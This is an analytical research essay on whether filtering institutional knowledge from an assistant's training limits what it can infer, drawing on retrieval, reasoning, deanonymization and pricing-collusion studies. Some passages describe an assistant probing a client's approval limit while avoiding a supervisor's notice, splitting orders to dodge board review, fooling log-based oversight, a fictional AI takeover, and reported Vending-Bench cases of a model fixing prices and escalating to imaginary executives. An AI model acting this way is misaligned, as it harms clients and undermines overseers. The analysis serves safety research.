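Small models can become much less accurate as the text they must search gets longer. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.7% of NoLiMa questions correctly with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000. Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On another question-answering task in the same study, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. Changing how Qwen2.5-7B encodes word positions raised its NoLiMa scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but accuracy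 still dropped with the longer text. Compressing the prompt would save money, but it lowered scores on both tasks.

NoLiMa is relevant to excluding knowledge from training because the model must use what it already knows to link the question to the passage. For example, a user might ask whether a bid needs any financial security, when the relevant clause mentions only a "bid bond". A model that has learned what a bid bond is can connect the two. An assistant trained on engineering alone might read the clause without recognizing that it is relevant, so excluding the concept would also make fetching less reliable.

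Larger models do better, at least on short texts. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on several benchmarks. The models had to answer each question and cite the lines that supported their answer. On one benchmark, where the answer depended on two separate facts, every leading model answered correctly and cited the right lines at least 98% of the time when the text was about 2,000 tokens long.

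There were more problems when a search program chose what the model would read. The program was far more likely to find at least one of the necessary passages than to find all of them. Cutting documents into short passages also removed the information about where each passage came from. In a procurement library, for example, the assistant might receive a paragraph with a tender threshold but no sign of which city or year it applies to. The comparison put search at a disadvantage, because the program had to search all 609 news articles, while models reading without search received a smaller set that always contained the answer. It also used only 50 questions.

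Researchers disagree about why longer contexts cause errors. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes the decline to length itself, while *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes it to competition among passages. *UNREAL* (2026) offers some evidence of competition. In its tests, the correct passage was always present, but other passages picked out by a search program did more harm than the same number of random ones. Five other cities' procurement rules might therefore confuse the assistant more than five chapters of a novel. Reading a selection of passages also worked better than reading the full context, which fits the decline on CL-bench as rule books grew longer.

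Knowledge in the weights can also be unreliable. A model may keep using last year's tender threshold even when it has been given the new notice. Banerjee and colleagues found that models became much worse at citing their evidence when the text contradicted what they had learned. An assistant trained without institutional knowledge would have fewer old rules to confuse with the new ones, so in this respect excluding that knowledge might make it follow documents more faithfully.

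### Putting facts together

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that a model often used a fact it had just read more flexibly than one it had learned. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either in its context or through fine-tuning, then tested what it could infer.

In one test, the training sentences gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, such as the title of a film the person had directed. After fine-tuning, the model almost never chose the right name when given the description. It was nearly always right when the sentences were in its context.

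Another test used a network of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. The model might learn that "gruds" are "abmes" and that "abmes" are "rony", and have to conclude that gruds are rony. Supplying the facts in context again worked better than fine-tuning on them, though by a smaller margin. When the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to, context had almost no advantage.

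Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model read the training documents and write down what followed from them, then adding these inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than putting the documents in context. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in context, because longer contexts confused the model.

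Other studies concern two-step questions. Suppose the assistant learns from one file that a water authority belongs to the environment ministry, and from another that the ministry approves no intakes in August. The assistant has to combine these facts to answer whether the authority will approve an intake in August.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recall each fact, but they did no better than guessing when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately. They usually succeeded when they could write out the intermediate step.

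An early version of the paper called this failure the "two-hop curse", but later experiments showed that it does not always occur. Models sometimes answered immediately when both facts were in the prompt, even among ten unrelated sets of facts. They also succeeded about 20% of the time when they had learned one fact through fine-tuning and the other in their original training.

Two studies of small models trained from scratch help explain the failure. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1% of two-step questions. Adding training text that combined facts about some of the people raised the two-step score to as much as 76% on new questions about those people, but the score stayed at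 about 1% for everyone else. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a similar failure to the model's later layers. When a fact had appeared only on its own in training, these layers had learned to output it but not to use it in reasoning.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model's reasoning intact but stores the new fact in the wrong form. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan. Asked for the head of state of that person's country, the model tends to name the old country's head of state. Shi found that the model's internal activity at the phrase "that person's country" still resembled its activity for the old country. When Shi replaced it with the model's activity when reading the word "Japan", the model regained most of its ability to answer such questions.

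Shi then changed the training so that the phrase itself would produce the right activity. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71% on 213 questions, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning and 54% on similar questions about facts it already knew. The method also worked on two other models of about the same size and on a larger one. But the model must already know the entity in the middle. The method could teach a model that a particular firm is a surety, but would not by itself teach it the concept of suretyship.

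Facts in the context can also be hard to combine. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to guess when the prompt contained distracting statements. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters had to follow a link in a text from one person to another and give the second person's birth year. They were right about half the time, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of that ability. Stronger models do much better. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best can reliably follow chains of five or six steps without writing down any reasoning.

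These results weaken the assumption that learned knowledge is always more useful than fetched knowledge. An assistant fine-tuned on a procurement code could end up able to recite the code but unable to apply two of its articles together. Putting the code in the context may avoid this problem. An assistant may therefore lose very little if the particular rules of one city are left out of its training.

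General concepts are probably different. Balesni and colleagues' models could combine a new fact with one they knew from their original training, which suggests that broad knowledge of institutions would help an assistant draw conclusions from a new rule. Ordinary training text also mentions banks, guarantees and contracts together in many combinations. Karmim and colleagues' results suggest that such combinations matter, but they don't show whether natural text has the same effect as their artificial examples.

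### Logs, withdrawn documents and late discoveries

The extra steps in fetching could make an assistant safer. Unlike with knowledge in the weights, the software can record every document the assistant opens, an operator can withdraw a document later, and the assistant can't build a plan around a fact before searching for it.

A log helps only if somebody reads it. If the assistant reads 20 average web pages once for each of the 1,000 jobs, it reads 50 million tokens, which costs $200 on Opus 5.5. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 2,500 hours to read the same pages. Machine reading has become much cheaper since 2024 but human reading has not, so supervisors will have to rely on samples, alarms or a second model, and a second model may overlook the same passages as the first.

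The log shows what the assistant read but not what it concluded. If strong models can combine five or six facts without writing anything down, a supervisor could see a list of harmless pages and miss the plan that connects them. Citations help less than they could, because Banerjee and colleagues found that models often cited only part of the evidence when an answer depended on two facts. Even so, a supervisor with an incomplete record knows more than one who has to guess which learned facts the model used.

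Withdrawing a document works well when the operator controls the library. Once the procurement guide is removed, the assistant can't open it on the next job, and nobody has to retrain the model. Prompt caching doesn't change this, because the model can use a cached guide only when a request includes it. But the operator can't withdraw a copy that a user has saved or a page on the public web. A note in persistent memory would also survive unless the operator found and deleted it. A short note on how to get a bid past the city's reviewers might contain all the assistant needed from the guide, and using it would also avoid most of the cost and delay of fetching.

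The effect on planning could be more valuable. An assistant that doesn't suspect a water authority exists won't search for one, so it can't build a harmful plan around it.

The protection applies only to knowledge that the assistant has to seek. If an operator loads the procurement guide into every job, the assistant has read it before it starts to plan. Loading it costs about $2 per 1,000 jobs, which gives operators little reason to leave a useful guide out, so cheaper reading weakens this protection as well. Even where the assistant has to search, an operator could instruct it in every job to find out who has to approve the work before it begins. The extra search and one page of results would add about two cents to the price of each job.

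## What task descriptions and user files reveal

An operator could stop the heat-exchanger assistant from looking up institutions by removing its search tool. The assistant could still learn about them from its users, because people describe work in terms of the organisation that wants it done and attach files they made for colleagues, usually without removing anything first.

### A brief, line by line

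Suppose an engineer at a consulting firm asks the assistant to design a condenser and attaches a forwarded email and a drawing of the old condenser.

| Part of the brief | What the design needs | What else the assistant can learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Condense 0.5 kg of steam a second. River water enters at up to 22 °C and must leave below 28 °C (see permit)." | The flow and the temperatures | Somebody issues permits for returning warm water to the river |
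| "Final drawings by 12 March. The order must go out before the budget year ends on 31 March." | Perhaps a limit on materials that take months to arrive | The client has to commit its money within a fixed year |
| Email: "Dana can approve up to 50,000. Anything above that goes to the board, which meets on the first Tuesday of the month." | Perhaps a cost limit | Who approves spending, up to what amount, and when |
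| Title block of the drawing: "Northway Tube. Approved: M.O. Revision C." | The revision letter | Who supplied the old condenser |
| File path: "Clients/Eastfield Waterworks/Tender/Rejected/condenser_v3" | Nothing | The client is a waterworks, it buys by tender, and it has probably turned down an earlier bid |

The engineer could delete the file path without affecting the design. The permit and the deadline are harder to separate from the task, because each limits the design as well as revealing something about the client.

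Some of the extra information is where the engineer never looks. STEP, a common file format for three-dimensional parts, is plain text, and its header has fields for the author, the author's organisation and the person who authorised the file. An engineer who opens the file in a design program sees a condenser, but a language model may also receive the header.

The assistant can also infer something that no line states. The first Tuesday of March is the 7th at the latest, so by 12 March the board has met, and it won't meet again until the budget year is over. Unless the board has already approved the purchase, the order can go out in time only if it costs 50,000 or less, so that Dana can approve it alone.

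An assistant that noticed this might look for a cheaper design, which the client would probably welcome. It might also suggest splitting the condenser purchase into two orders of 30,000. Purchasing rules often forbid splitting an order to avoid the board's review, but an assistant without institutional knowledge wouldn't know that.

### Harmless items that combine

Database researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) describes a department with only one female professor. If the database releases the total salary of all the professors and the total for the men, anyone can find her salary by subtraction. The paper calls preventing such disclosures the *inference problem*. The related *aggregation problem* arises when a collection of items is more sensitive than any item in it.

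Refusing questions about very small groups doesn't stop someone from working out one person's data, because they can subtract the total for everyone else from the overall total. Some of the controls Denning and Schlörer surveyed evaluate each question separately. Others record earlier answers and check what a new answer would reveal when combined with them.

Someone checking the condenser brief line by line would probably let through the deadline, the approval limit and the date of the board meeting. If the assistant has persistent memory, the three facts could even arrive in different briefs, weeks apart. The checker would then need a record of everything the assistant had already received.

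Briefs are also harder to check for what they reveal than tables of statistics. The figures in a table add up to totals, so a program can calculate at least some of the withheld figures that a reader could work out by subtraction. Sentences in a brief have no such fixed relations, and readers combine them with background knowledge that the checker can't list.

In secrecy law, the same idea is called the *mosaic theory*. The legal scholar David Pozen, quoted by the national security law website Just Security, explains that pieces of information with little or no use separately can become significant together. The US government has used the theory to classify documents and to refuse freedom-of-information requests. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls it uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. Pozen argued in 2005 that the theory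 is especially prone to abuse, according to an interview published by WNYC Studios.

An operator who relied only on the theory could justify deleting every line of the brief, since any line might reveal something when combined with other information. To decide what to remove, the operator needs evidence of what models can infer.

### What models infer from ordinary text

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked the models to infer up to eight attributes of each person, such as location, age and income. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess matched the researchers' labels 85.5% of the time. Unlike the models, the researchers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web when they made the labels.

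In one example, a commuter complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this manoeuvre. Within the same family, larger models did better. Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion.

More recent work suggests that models can recognise organisations as well as people. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, masked the company names, personal names and stock-market symbols in transcripts of 327 calls in which executives discussed their company's results with analysts. They then asked a 27-billion-parameter model to identify the company in each. Without searching, it gave the exact stock-market symbol for 66% of the transcripts. A small waterworks would be much harder to recognise than a listed company, and a brief contains far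 less text than an earnings call.

A search tool makes identification easier still. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their real identities. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts. Agents with web search correctly identified 226 of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their own names are easier to find than most. The agents also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, although the researchers had to judge those matches themselves.

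In all these studies, researchers asked the model to make the inference. The results therefore show what models can infer, but not how often an assistant would do so unprompted while designing a condenser.

### What a filtered model could infer

All these models had broad social knowledge, and many of their inferences depended on it. GPT-4 could link hook turns to Melbourne only because it had read about them. Staab and colleagues rated how hard each attribute was for a person to infer, and the second-hardest group often required looking something up, such as where a particular local drink is popular. GPT-4 did better on this group than on the next easier one, which needed more reasoning but less looking up. Filtering would remove much of that advantage.

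The amount of training text may matter too. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that Qwen3 models, trained on 36 trillion tokens, inferred personal attributes better than Llama 2 models, trained on 2 trillion. The paper suggests that more varied text may teach a model more associations between clues and attributes. But the two families differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about filtering.

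A filtered assistant would probably be poor at recognising a client from a masked brief, or at guessing how waterworks usually behave. It could still work out the problem with the board meeting, since the brief contains the dates and the limit. For that it needs only a calendar and some idea of what "approve" means, which it could learn from engineering drawings, since these routinely have an approval box.

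If this is right, filtering protects general facts about the outside world better than facts about the assistant's client. A plan to get something past the Eastfield board would depend heavily on facts about the client. This is only a prediction, because none of these studies tested a model without social knowledge.

### Redacting the brief

The simplest remedy is to delete names and other revealing details before the text reaches the assistant. Staab and colleagues tested a commercial tool that removed places, organisations, dates and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on attributes that people had stated outright, but only from 78% to 64% on those that took more reasoning.

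Newer tools have the same weakness. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao et al., 2026) tested 12 of them on invented texts based on US population statistics. A language model then tried to infer enough from each redacted text to narrow the subject down to fewer than five people. The risk of re-identification was 44% when the original text gave identifying details in a standard form and 69% when the form was unusual. Most tools failed to reduce the risk from details that the text only implied. Tools based on language models removed identifying text more precisely than older ones but needed more computation.

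Manual redaction doesn't necessarily work better. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how users try to protect themselves from such inferences, notes that it falls short because it is tedious.

Redaction could still remove many details that a task doesn't need. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) measured how much sensitive detail they could remove from real chatbot requests before the answers got worse. They started with a heavily redacted version of each request and gradually restored details until another model judged the answer to be as good as the answer to the original request. GPT-5 answered as well with 85.7% of the sensitive details removed and another 8.6% made vaguer, while a model with half a billion parameters needed 69.7% of the details unchanged.

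A capable assistant may therefore need much less detail in its brief than a weak one. Asking the assistant which details it needs is a poor way to find out, because the models in the study tended to keep more than necessary, and the assistant would have to read the full brief to answer. Zhou and colleagues also found that other models recovered the deleted details from the remaining text less than 8% of the time. This is more encouraging than the *RAT-Bench* result, perhaps because Krčo and colleagues deliberately filled their texts with identifying details.

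Redaction can also change how a model interprets the remaining text. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to judge from earnings calls whether a company's credit rating would fall. Its judgements were less accurate when they masked names, numbers and other details. About 59% of the loss in accuracy arose because the model relied on the same passage as before but judged its risk differently. They explain that a plan to lay off 10,000 workers may be a bad sign at a failing retailer but a good one at a profitable technology company.

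Masking names would probably do less harm to an engineering design, because the steam flow in a condenser doesn't depend on the client's name, but masking numbers would ruin it. A tool would have to keep 28 °C and delete 50,000. Even then, the assistant could learn from the email that Dana approves small purchases and the board approves large ones.

### Rewriting it in physical terms

Somebody could write a new brief that contains only physical requirements, as Drexler's outline for engineering design would, instead of deleting words from the existing one. This removes the approval chain completely, along with the reasons for the requirements.

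| Reason in the original | Physical requirement | What the assistant can no longer judge |
|---|---|---|
| The river permit sets a temperature limit | Water leaves below 28 °C | Whether a slight excess on the hottest day of the year is acceptable |
| The client needs delivery this summer | Use only the tubes on this list | Whether a better tube would be worth the wait |
| Dana can approve up to 50,000 | At most 40 m² of tube surface | Whether a cheaper casing could pay for more surface |

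Without the reasons, the assistant may treat a preference as an absolute limit and miss a better design that the client would have accepted. It may also make the opposite mistake, giving up half a degree to save material and breaking the permit.

The writer can prevent some of these mistakes by being more exact, for example by saying that the water must stay below 28 °C at all times. But the writer has to anticipate the question. Suppose the permit applies where the water re-enters the river, after it has mixed with cooler water from another part of the plant. An assistant that had read the permit might have proposed a smaller condenser with a warmer outlet. If the new brief sets the limit at the condenser, the assistant has no reason to consider that design.

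The physical requirements would still reveal a little. The list of tubes suggests what suppliers keep in stock, and the range of river temperatures hints at the climate. This illustrates Kumar and Garrabrant's point that a puzzle contains information about its designer. A filtered assistant would probably learn much less about institutions from these clues than from the forwarded email.

### Putting a person in between

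One rewritten brief may not be enough, because the assistant will sometimes need to ask about a requirement. The firm could appoint someone to deal with the client, write the physical brief, answer the assistant's questions and turn the finished design into a bid. The assistant would never receive the client's files.

The answers can still disclose information. If the assistant asks whether the water could reach 28.5 °C for two hours a year, the reply "I'll have to check with the authority" reveals that an outside body controls the limit. A safer reply would be "fixed" or "adjustable". Over a long job, even these replies would show the assistant which limits someone can change, so the firm would need to keep a record of the answers, as some of the database controls do.

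This arrangement costs far more than the few cents of having a model read a document, because the person has to understand both heat exchangers and the client. A language model with ordinary training could do the work more cheaply, but this second system would have institutional knowledge. The firm would have to control what it passes on, perhaps by allowing only typed data fields such as a temperature or a length.

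The person also becomes the only one who can check whether the requirements are right. If they copy 28 °C from an old permit and the current limit is 26 °C, the assistant will design a condenser that follows the brief but exceeds the legal limit. An assistant that has the current permit can compare it with the brief and point out the discrepancy.

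## Inferring rules and institutions from feedback over long runs

Even if the heat-exchanger assistant never receives the client's files, it can learn which of its designs the client approves or refuses, and each answer is evidence of how the client decides. Language models did badly on CL-bench tasks that required working out rules from records, but an assistant in use for months can also try things and observe the results.

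Programs that had never read anything about economics provide the clearest evidence of how much feedback alone can teach.

### Pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms selling similar products. A separate program set each firm's price using *Q-learning*, a simple trial-and-error method. In every period each program chose one of 15 prices, and a fixed formula determined how much customers bought. The programs could see each other's past prices but couldn't communicate, and they started with no information about customers, costs or competition.

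A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates of how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation. Here a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. There were 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 15 possible prices in each, so the table had 3,375 cells. After every period the program updated one cell:

*new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the next situation)*

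In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the weight on future profit δ was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly often chose the price with the highest value in the table.

If a unit costs 1 to make, ordinary competition between these firms leads to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist would charge about 1.93. The programs settled on prices between the two. On average they earned 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

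To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and both prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. Economists call it *collusion* when firms keep prices high by punishing any firm that undercuts the others. When Calvano and colleagues made the programs give much less weight to future profit, or removed their memory of past prices, most of the extra profit disappeared.

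### How long it took, and what the programs had learned

With typical settings the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years if firms changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that profits started to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation, where a whole session takes seconds.

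Training in a simulation helps only to a limited extent when programs later face new partners. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had learned with different partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The new pairs learned to coordinate again in less than a tenth of the original time, though at somewhat lower profits. Relearning still took tens of thousands of periods. If each period lasts five minutes, 30,000 periods take more than three months.

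Researchers also disagree about whether the programs learned to punish. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in nearly the same environment and reproduced both the high prices and the response to a forced cut. They then forced one program to *raise* its price, which gave its rival nothing to punish, but the rival still cut its price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, the programs ended up at the same prices from every possible starting point, so they would have returned to those prices after any disturbance.

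A real punishment also has to make cheating unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan for cheating on each partner and found that it would have raised profits by 17.5% on average, but the programs had never tried it. For five pairs trained until they stabilised, as in the original study, the gain was 10.4%.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noted that after a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further, which is hard to explain if prices are only drifting back to a resting point. But high prices don't require punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that they can arise between reasonable pricing programs that make no threats, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can become locked into high prices once they stop experimenting.

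The results also depend on how the programs learn. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), most of this research covers a few algorithms, mainly Q-learning, and one study found no collusion when the programs experimented enough. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices moved much closer to the competitive level when the programs could choose from 200 prices instead of 15.

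On either account, programs with no concept of a competitor or a market learned from profits alone to set prices above the competitive level. Leaving economics out of an assistant's training would not prevent this.

The programs mostly learned a habit that worked with one partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different runs without further learning, 80% of the price increase disappeared. An assistant that learned from feedback in this way might become good at dealing with the Eastfield waterworks while learning little about waterworks in general. This would limit how far the knowledge spreads, but it wouldn't help Eastfield.

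### Agents that learned to barter

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a richer economy. Their agents were neural networks that started with random weights and acted in a simulated landscape of fruit trees. Apple Farmers harvested apples easily but got more reward from eating bananas, while the reverse was true for Banana Farmers. Agents could offer trades, such as one apple for one banana.

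The agents learned to harvest the fruit they were good at producing and trade it for the fruit they preferred. When apples were scarce, their price in bananas rose. When the researchers divided the map with walls, different prices emerged on each side. Agents in the apple-rich region mostly gave three apples for a banana, while those in the banana-rich region gave three bananas for two apples.

Some agents in the region between the other two became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive, but only when the researchers made trees scarce there. With a quarter of the usual number of trees, half the agents in the middle region became merchants, and they earned 22% to 32% more than their neighbours who didn't.

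Nobody had given the agents any economic knowledge, but the researchers had put some into the environment. When two nearby agents made compatible offers, the software swapped their fruit automatically, so neither agent could take the other's fruit and leave. Removing this feature or changing certain others stopped the agents from trading:

| Environment or agent | Did the agents trade? |
|---|---|
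| Automatic swaps and a penalty for going hungry | Yes, consistently |
| Agents can only drop fruit or hand it over | No |
| No penalty for going hungry | Almost never |
| No hunger penalty, but each farmer can harvest only one kind of fruit | Yes, but they took longer to start |
| Walking costs four times as much | Very little |
| An older learning algorithm | No |

The hunger penalty gave agents a reason to carry spare fruit. Without it, they immediately ate what they had or spent their time inefficiently harvesting their favourite fruit, so they rarely had anything to offer. Handing fruit over failed because an agent that gave away an apple got nothing back, as the other agent hadn't learned to trade either.

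Johanson and colleagues note that in the real world conventions and institutions such as private property make exchange dependable. Their agents never developed such an institution, but they learned to use one that the software enforced. An assistant working in the real economy can likewise use existing contracts and invoices, which is easier than inventing them. If it has access to an ordering system, a supplier will usually deliver what it orders. It can learn that orders produce deliveries without knowing why suppliers keep their promises.

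The experiment shows that AI systems can learn to trade from feedback, but training took about 800 million steps, far more than a real job would allow.

### How much an answer can reveal

There is a limit to how much any learner can get from feedback, however intelligent it is. Suppose each answer can take one of *k* values. After *T* answers there are at most *k*^*T* possible histories, so the answers can distinguish at most *k*^*T* hidden rules. Measured in bits:

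*information about the rule ≤ T × log₂(k)*

A plain approval or refusal carries at most one bit of information. Suppose Dana at the waterworks can approve purchases up to some limit, which is one of 1,000 possible amounts. Identifying the limit takes log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits. An assistant that suspects a limit can find it in ten answers by always proposing a price in the middle of the remaining range, so that each answer halves the range.

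Ten is the best case, and several things can make the search longer:

- **Predictable answers.** If the assistant is already 90% sure that Dana will approve a design, her answer gives it only about 0.47 bits on average. If it always submits cheap designs, it will learn almost nothing about the limit.
- **Unreliable answers.** If one decision in ten is wrong at random, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, and the assistant will need at least 19 or so.
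- **Several possible causes.** Dana may also care about delivery dates or dislike a particular supplier.

Prior knowledge shortens the search. An assistant that knew that organisations tend to choose round numbers might consider only 20 possible limits and need five answers. The effect is larger for complicated rules. Suppose a client's decision depends on ten yes-or-no features of a bid, such as whether it includes a warranty. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of these features, and if any of them could be acceptable, the assistant may have to test them all. If it knows that the client requires exactly one of the features and ignores the rest, it can identify that feature with four answers.

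An assistant that doesn't suspect a spending limit has no reason to search for one. Johanson and colleagues note more generally that no amount of evidence can support a possibility the learner gives zero probability. But an engineering assistant would probably suspect some kind of limit, since its training would include many maximum pressures and temperatures. It might decide that Dana refuses any condenser with more than 40 m² of tube surface. Larger condensers cost more, so this rule would work well until the price of tubing changed.

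The assistant would never learn from the approvals that a board can authorise larger purchases. To discover this, it would have to try something new, such as asking who else could approve the design. Learners rarely find such actions by chance because, as Johanson and colleagues explain, the probability of producing a particular sequence at random shrinks exponentially with its length. If getting to the board takes six correct steps with 20 choices at each, a random attempt has a 1 in 64 million chance of succeeding.

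Clients often reply with more than a yes or no. A client who writes "Anything above 50,000 goes to the board" reveals in one email both the limit and who handles larger amounts. An operator could withhold such details from the system by passing on only approvals and refusals. A thousand of those carry at most 1,000 bits, as much as 125 characters of uncompressed text. That is far too little to convey a long procurement code but more than enough for many spending limits.

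Searching for the limit could also look strange to a supervisor, who might question bids of 500, 250, 375 and 437 thousand for similar condensers. The assistant would attract less attention if it learned from the ordinary variation in its work, but it would need more jobs to find the limit.

### "That Alien Message"

The bound is the most a perfect learner could learn from the answers, and real learners can learn far less. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, each program observed one of 15 rival prices in each period, which gives at most 3.9 bits. That is about 3.3 million bits over 850,000 periods, while writing down the rival's final strategy takes fewer than 900. The comparison is a little unfair because the rival was also learning and kept changing its strategy, but it still suggests that a better learner might need far less experience.

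Eliezer Yudkowsky took this idea to an extreme in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average person is much cleverer than in ours, the stars begin to change in brightness, one every second. The changes are a binary message from another universe, whose inhabitants are simulating this world and think far more slowly than the simulated people do. The simulated people study each fragment for years, and eventually understand the aliens' physics and psychology well enough to take over the aliens' world before the aliens notice.

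In the story, people represent a fast AI system and the aliens represent its human operators. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* summarises the story's scientific claim that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently, and that a large enough team could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture.

A commenter on the story replied that facts about a world's physics narrow down the possible psychologies of its inhabitants but still leave a very wide range, so they would be a poor guide to manipulating those inhabitants. The argument is even stronger for institutions, because physics doesn't determine which days a board meets or what a permit office is called.

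Computation is another difficulty. The bound gives the number of answers a learner needs to choose among the possible rules, but not the time it takes to consider them all. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules that take 100 bits to write down, and no computer could check them one by one. A practical learner has to try the likely rules first, and it would need knowledge of institutions to judge which rules are likely.

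Both replies are weaker for a real assistant than for the people in the story. The assistant reads a human language, and even its technical material carries traces of the people who wrote it. Its clients also keep answering, so it doesn't have to deduce everything from a few frames. The story is a good reason not to assume a channel is safe just because it is narrow, but it gives no estimate of what an actual model could infer.

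### Does a capable agent have to model its institutions?

Richens and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices across different goals can reconstruct that model. The result bears on whether an assistant could become good at getting things done through organisations without learning how they behave.

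An example illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose an agent can file 100 permit applications with a water authority and must choose whether to aim for more than *r* approvals or for *r* or fewer. If *r* is 10, a competent agent aims for more than 10, and if *r* is 95, it probably aims for 95 or fewer. If it switches when *r* is about 70, its choices show that it expects the authority to approve about 70% of applications. Similar questions about other actions would reveal the rest of the model.

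The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the complete state of its environment, that what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action, and that the agent comes close enough to the best possible performance on a large and varied set of goals. No one can observe a real client's complete state, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. It also shows that the result holds for less general agents than the original theorem required.

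If these assumptions hold for an assistant whose goals include obtaining permits, winning tenders and getting invoices paid, its behaviour must contain accurate predictions of how authorities, buyers and accounts departments respond. If filtering keeps this knowledge out of its training data, the assistant either picks it up later or stays bad at these goals.

The theorem doesn't apply in the same way to an assistant that only designs condensers, because it could achieve all its goals with a model of steam, water and metal alone. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. A developer can therefore hope to keep a narrow assistant ignorant of institutions, but not an assistant that has to deal successfully with many of them.

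The model the theorem guarantees may also be shallow. An agent may have learned that the authority approves 70% of applications but not that a statute requires the authority to publish its reasons. An agent with more varied goals has to predict more of these details.

### Language models running a shop

The learners in the pricing and fruit experiments started with no prior knowledge, but a language model already knows a great deal when it starts a job, so it is harder to tell what it has learned from experience. Simulated businesses are a good example of this difficulty.

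*Vending-Bench* (2025) puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model orders products by email, sets prices and pays its costs over a long run. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine and concluded the system had broken down. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, searched the web for ways to contact the chief executive, and sent an urgent message to an "Executive Team". It then announced it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging fees, it protested in an email headed "EMERGENCY".

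Claude erred partly because it had too much institutional knowledge. It had learned that companies have support teams and executives who handle emergencies, and it relied on this even when the simulation gave no sign of any. An assistant without that knowledge would have been less likely to write to imaginary executives, though it might also not have known how to order stock.

Later versions also show that using prior knowledge can be much faster than trial and error. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its competitors to fix prices in Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run competing machines. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices, but Claude had already learned about price-fixing in training and could propose it in an email. Leaving economics out of training might have made a large difference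 in this case.

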